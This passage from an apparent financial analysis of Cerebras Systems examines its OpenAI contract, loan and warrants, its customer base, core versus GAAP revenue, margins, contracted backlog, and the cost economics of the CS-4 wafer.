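The OpenAI contract implies a rough wholesale price of $5 to $9 million per megawatt per year. If twelve CS-3s can run Kimi K2.6 for 60 people at 981 tokens per second each, a megawatt of these machines would generate about 6.7 trillion tokens a year if they were never idle. That would cost OpenAI roughly $0.80 to $1.30 per million tokens, or $3 to $5 if the machines were busy only a quarter of the time. OpenAI's own models may well be larger than Kimi, which would raise these figures.

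### OpenAI is customer, lender and future shareholder

In December 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, worth more than $20 billion. The services run for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend them to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The capacity supports Codex-Spark, a coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, and the Ultrafast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol.

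In January 2026, OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6% interest to help build that capacity. Cerebras can repay the loan in computing services instead of cash, so it works much like an advance payment. Cerebras still owed $918 million at the end of June. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, the remaining debt may become due at once.

OpenAI also received a warrant, which is a right to buy Cerebras shares at a fixed price. The warrant vests in stages, as OpenAI funds the loan, Cerebras delivers capacity, and the two companies meet targets for payments or Cerebras's market value. Cerebras has given warrants to other customers too:

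| Customer | Maximum shares | Price per share | Value at the $185 IPO price, if all vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.4 million | $0.00001 | $6.2 billion |
| G42 | 3.5 million | $0.01 | $650 million |
| Amazon | 2.7 million | $100 | $230 million |

These are high-end values, because the shares later fell below $185 and part of OpenAI's warrant depends on buying the extra 1.25 gigawatts. Even so, the warrants amount to a large discount. OpenAI got the right to 4.5 million shares just for lending Cerebras $1 billion at interest. Cerebras valued those shares at $82.02 each when it granted the warrant, or $366 million in total, which is a generous reward for the loan. Amazon's warrant is much less generous, because it has value only while the shares trade above $100, and 90% of it vests only as Amazon makes payments to Cerebras.

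These terms make the $20 billion contract weaker evidence of what speed is worth, because OpenAI is buying both capacity and a stake in its supplier. A customer without the warrant might have agreed to pay less.

### The other customers

Most of Cerebras's revenue still comes from customers other than OpenAI, which contributed $16.9 million, about 9% of the total, in the first quarter of 2026. Two related customers accounted for 74%. The filing lists them only as Customer A and Customer B, but they are almost certainly the technology group G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, both in Abu Dhabi. The filing includes both names among Cerebras's significant customers, and 64% of the quarter's revenue came from customers with billing addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

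Amazon has signed a definitive agreement to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres. Oracle is adding Cerebras inference to its cloud, with availability expected in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). On 12 November, Cerebras announced a deal with Microsoft but gave few details. Feldman said the deal should start producing revenue in the first quarter of 2027.

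Wheatley notes that Cerebras's order backlog barely grew in the third quarter, which did little to settle concerns that these cloud deals are small. The Oracle and Amazon deals may be small, but the backlog figure is little evidence about Microsoft's. It stops at the end of September, and Feldman said the companies had signed about a month before the announcement, so in mid-October.

Among smaller customers, coding companies fit the product best. Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, and Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions, signed for cloud capacity in the second quarter. Cerebras also lists the payments company Block, the design company Figma, the research service AlphaSense and the drug maker GSK as users of its service for AI agents.

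Most large cloud customers buy dedicated capacity on take-or-pay terms, which means they pay for the machines whether or not they use them. Others pay per token. Cerebras says many customers start that way and move to dedicated capacity as they grow. It also argues that customers who get used to fast inference find it hard to go back, because their own users come to expect it. This is plausible for a product built around instant responses, but a rival with similar speed could still win those customers over.

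### Is Anthropic a customer?

Some launch coverage named Anthropic's Claude among the chatbots that the CS-4 could serve, but apparently only as an example of a suitable model. Anthropic is not on any of the customer lists cited here. In its first-quarter filing, Cerebras names OpenAI, G42, the Abu Dhabi university and Amazon as significant customers. Its August results add the coding companies and the other businesses listed above, and reports on the November results add Oracle and Microsoft.

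A deal of any size with Anthropic would be major news for Cerebras investors, so Cerebras would have strong reason to announce one. Claude could still run on Cerebras's wafers through Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to Claude and should offer Cerebras's disaggregated inference in early 2027. But Amazon would need Anthropic's cooperation to adapt Claude to the hardware, and no such plan appears to be public.

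### What "core" revenue adds and removes

Cerebras reported third-quarter core revenue of $230.9 million, 70% more than a year earlier. Under standard American accounting rules, known as GAAP, revenue was $210.8 million, up 55%. The company makes two adjustments to get from one to the other:

$$\text{core revenue} = \text{GAAP revenue} - \text{pass-through revenue} + \text{warrant amortization}$$

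Pass-through revenue is money that customers such as OpenAI repay Cerebras for rent, power and other data-centre costs. Cerebras earns almost nothing on this revenue. In the second quarter, it billed customers $14.5 million for these costs and spent $14.1 million on them. Excluding both amounts gives a clearer view of the core business.

The adjustment for warrants is more debatable. If Cerebras sells a machine for $1 million and gives the buyer shares worth $200,000, it must count the shares as a discount under GAAP and report $800,000 of revenue. In core revenue, it counts the full $1 million. Cerebras argues that the discount involves no cash and does not reflect its prices or the cost of its products. But the discount still costs its shareholders, since each new share reduces their portion of the company.

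| Millions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | about 16 |
| Warrant amortization | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| GAAP gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Net loss | 14 | 451 | about 150 |

The difference between core and GAAP figures was largest for hardware in the second quarter. Cerebras reported $82.1 million of core hardware revenue, but warrants offset $28 million of it. Its gross margin on hardware, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the machines, was 39% by the core measure and less than 2% under GAAP. Core figures are a fair guide to how much customers are buying, but GAAP is a better measure of whether the sales are profitable.

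Cerebras expects the warrants to keep reducing its GAAP revenue until as late as October 2031. At the end of June, it had $1.1 billion of them on its balance sheet still to deduct.

### Why the margin fell

Cloud services now bring in most of the revenue. In the third quarter, GAAP cloud revenue rose 265% from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) puts core hardware revenue at $86 million, so hardware sales shrank even without the effect of the warrants.

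Yicai also reports a gross margin of 20%, against the 35.7% analysts expected. It doesn't specify the measure, but the figure is almost certainly GAAP. Cerebras had forecast a core margin of 38 to 40%, and adding back the warrants and a likely amount of stock compensation raises the 20% to roughly 37 to 41%.

GAAP gross margin fell most sharply between the first and second quarters, by 30 percentage points. Core margin fell by only 6 points, from 47% to 41%, so most of the drop came from warrants, stock compensation and pass-through costs. The 6-point fall reflects a real rise in costs, and core margin on cloud services fell further, from 53% to 42%. MarketBeat (2026) reports that managers had warned of a temporary decline while Cerebras rented other companies' capacity and built its own data centres. If that is the main cause, the margin should recover as the new sites open, though further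 construction delays would postpone the recovery.

Stock compensation also explains most of the net loss. Going public in May triggered the terms on years of employee share awards, and Cerebras had to record most of the expense at once. It came to $377 million of the second quarter's $451 million loss. In the third quarter, stock compensation was $155 million and the net loss was 67 cents per share, or roughly $150 million. (Wheatley describes the 67 cents as excluding stock compensation, but that can't be right, because the core operating loss was only about $32 million.)

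Excluding these items, Cerebras still operates at a loss. Its core operating margin was -14% in the third quarter, better than its forecast of about -24%. It raised its forecast of 2026 core revenue from about $860 million in June to between $940 million and $960 million in November. Feldman expects revenue to triple in 2027.

### A long wait for most of the money

Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, more than 27 times what it expects to earn in 2026. In its first-quarter filing, when the total was $25 billion, it gave a schedule:

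| Period | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 16% | $4.0 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 45% | $11.3 billion |
| Later | 39% | $9.8 billion |

If revenue triples in 2027 and then holds steady for a quarter, Cerebras will take in about $4.3 billion between April 2026 and March 2028. Contracts it had signed by March 2026 account for most of that, so the near-term plan looks well covered. But 84% of the contracted revenue comes after March 2028, and OpenAI owes roughly three-quarters of the contracted total. Cerebras therefore depends on OpenAI wanting the capacity, and being able to pay for it, until about 2032.

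To serve that contract, Cerebras signed long-term data-centre leases in the first half of 2026 that will cost about $3.9 billion over their terms. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for the rent on the capacity it uses. If OpenAI left, Cerebras would still owe the rent and would have to find other customers for the space, possibly while repaying the rest of the loan. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could reduce this risk, but only if they order much more.

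### Does the CS-4 improve the return?

A CS-4 wafer should cost about as much to build as a CS-3 wafer but generate tokens nearly twice as fast. Xie and colleagues therefore call the new machine a "no-brainer" for customers, who could earn almost double the token revenue from the same hardware spending.

The hardware is only part of the investment, however. A CS-4 wafer needs almost twice as much power, so it also takes up almost twice as much of a data centre. With $450,000 of parts per wafer, $10 million per megawatt for the building and a quarter more power for cooling and other losses, the figures are:

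| | CS-3 | CS-4, per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Share of the building | $290,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | $740,000 | $990,000 |
| Relative output | 1 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of output | $740,000 | $495,000 |

Output per dollar rises by about half on these assumptions. But Cerebras is short of buildings rather than machines, and a megawatt of CS-4s does only slightly more work than a megawatt of CS-3s. To earn much more from each site, Cerebras has to charge more for the extra speed or keep the old speed and serve about twice as many people.

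An operator also has to buy a whole set of wafers before it can sell any tokens from a large model. Xie and colleagues estimate that serving 256 DeepSeek V4 Pro requests at once takes $20 million of hardware, which comes to about $570 an hour over four years. That is $2.20 an hour per active request if the system is always full, and $22 if it is a tenth full on average. A GPU operator can start with one rack and add more as demand grows.

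Take-or-pay contracts move this risk to the customer, which is one reason a huge buyer like OpenAI suits Cerebras. On the pay-per-token service, Cerebras carries the risk itself, separately for every large model, because each needs its own wafers. This probably helps explain why its public service offers so few large models.

Faster GPU software could also push prices down. In the 50-call example, TileRT's speed of nearly 500 tokens per second would save more than four-fifths as much time as 2,000 tokens per second would, though it serves only one request at a time. Cerebras can still charge more for long chains of reasoning, where the higher speed saves minutes instead of seconds. For shorter tasks, its prices will depend on how cheaply GPU operators can offer hundreds of tokens per second.
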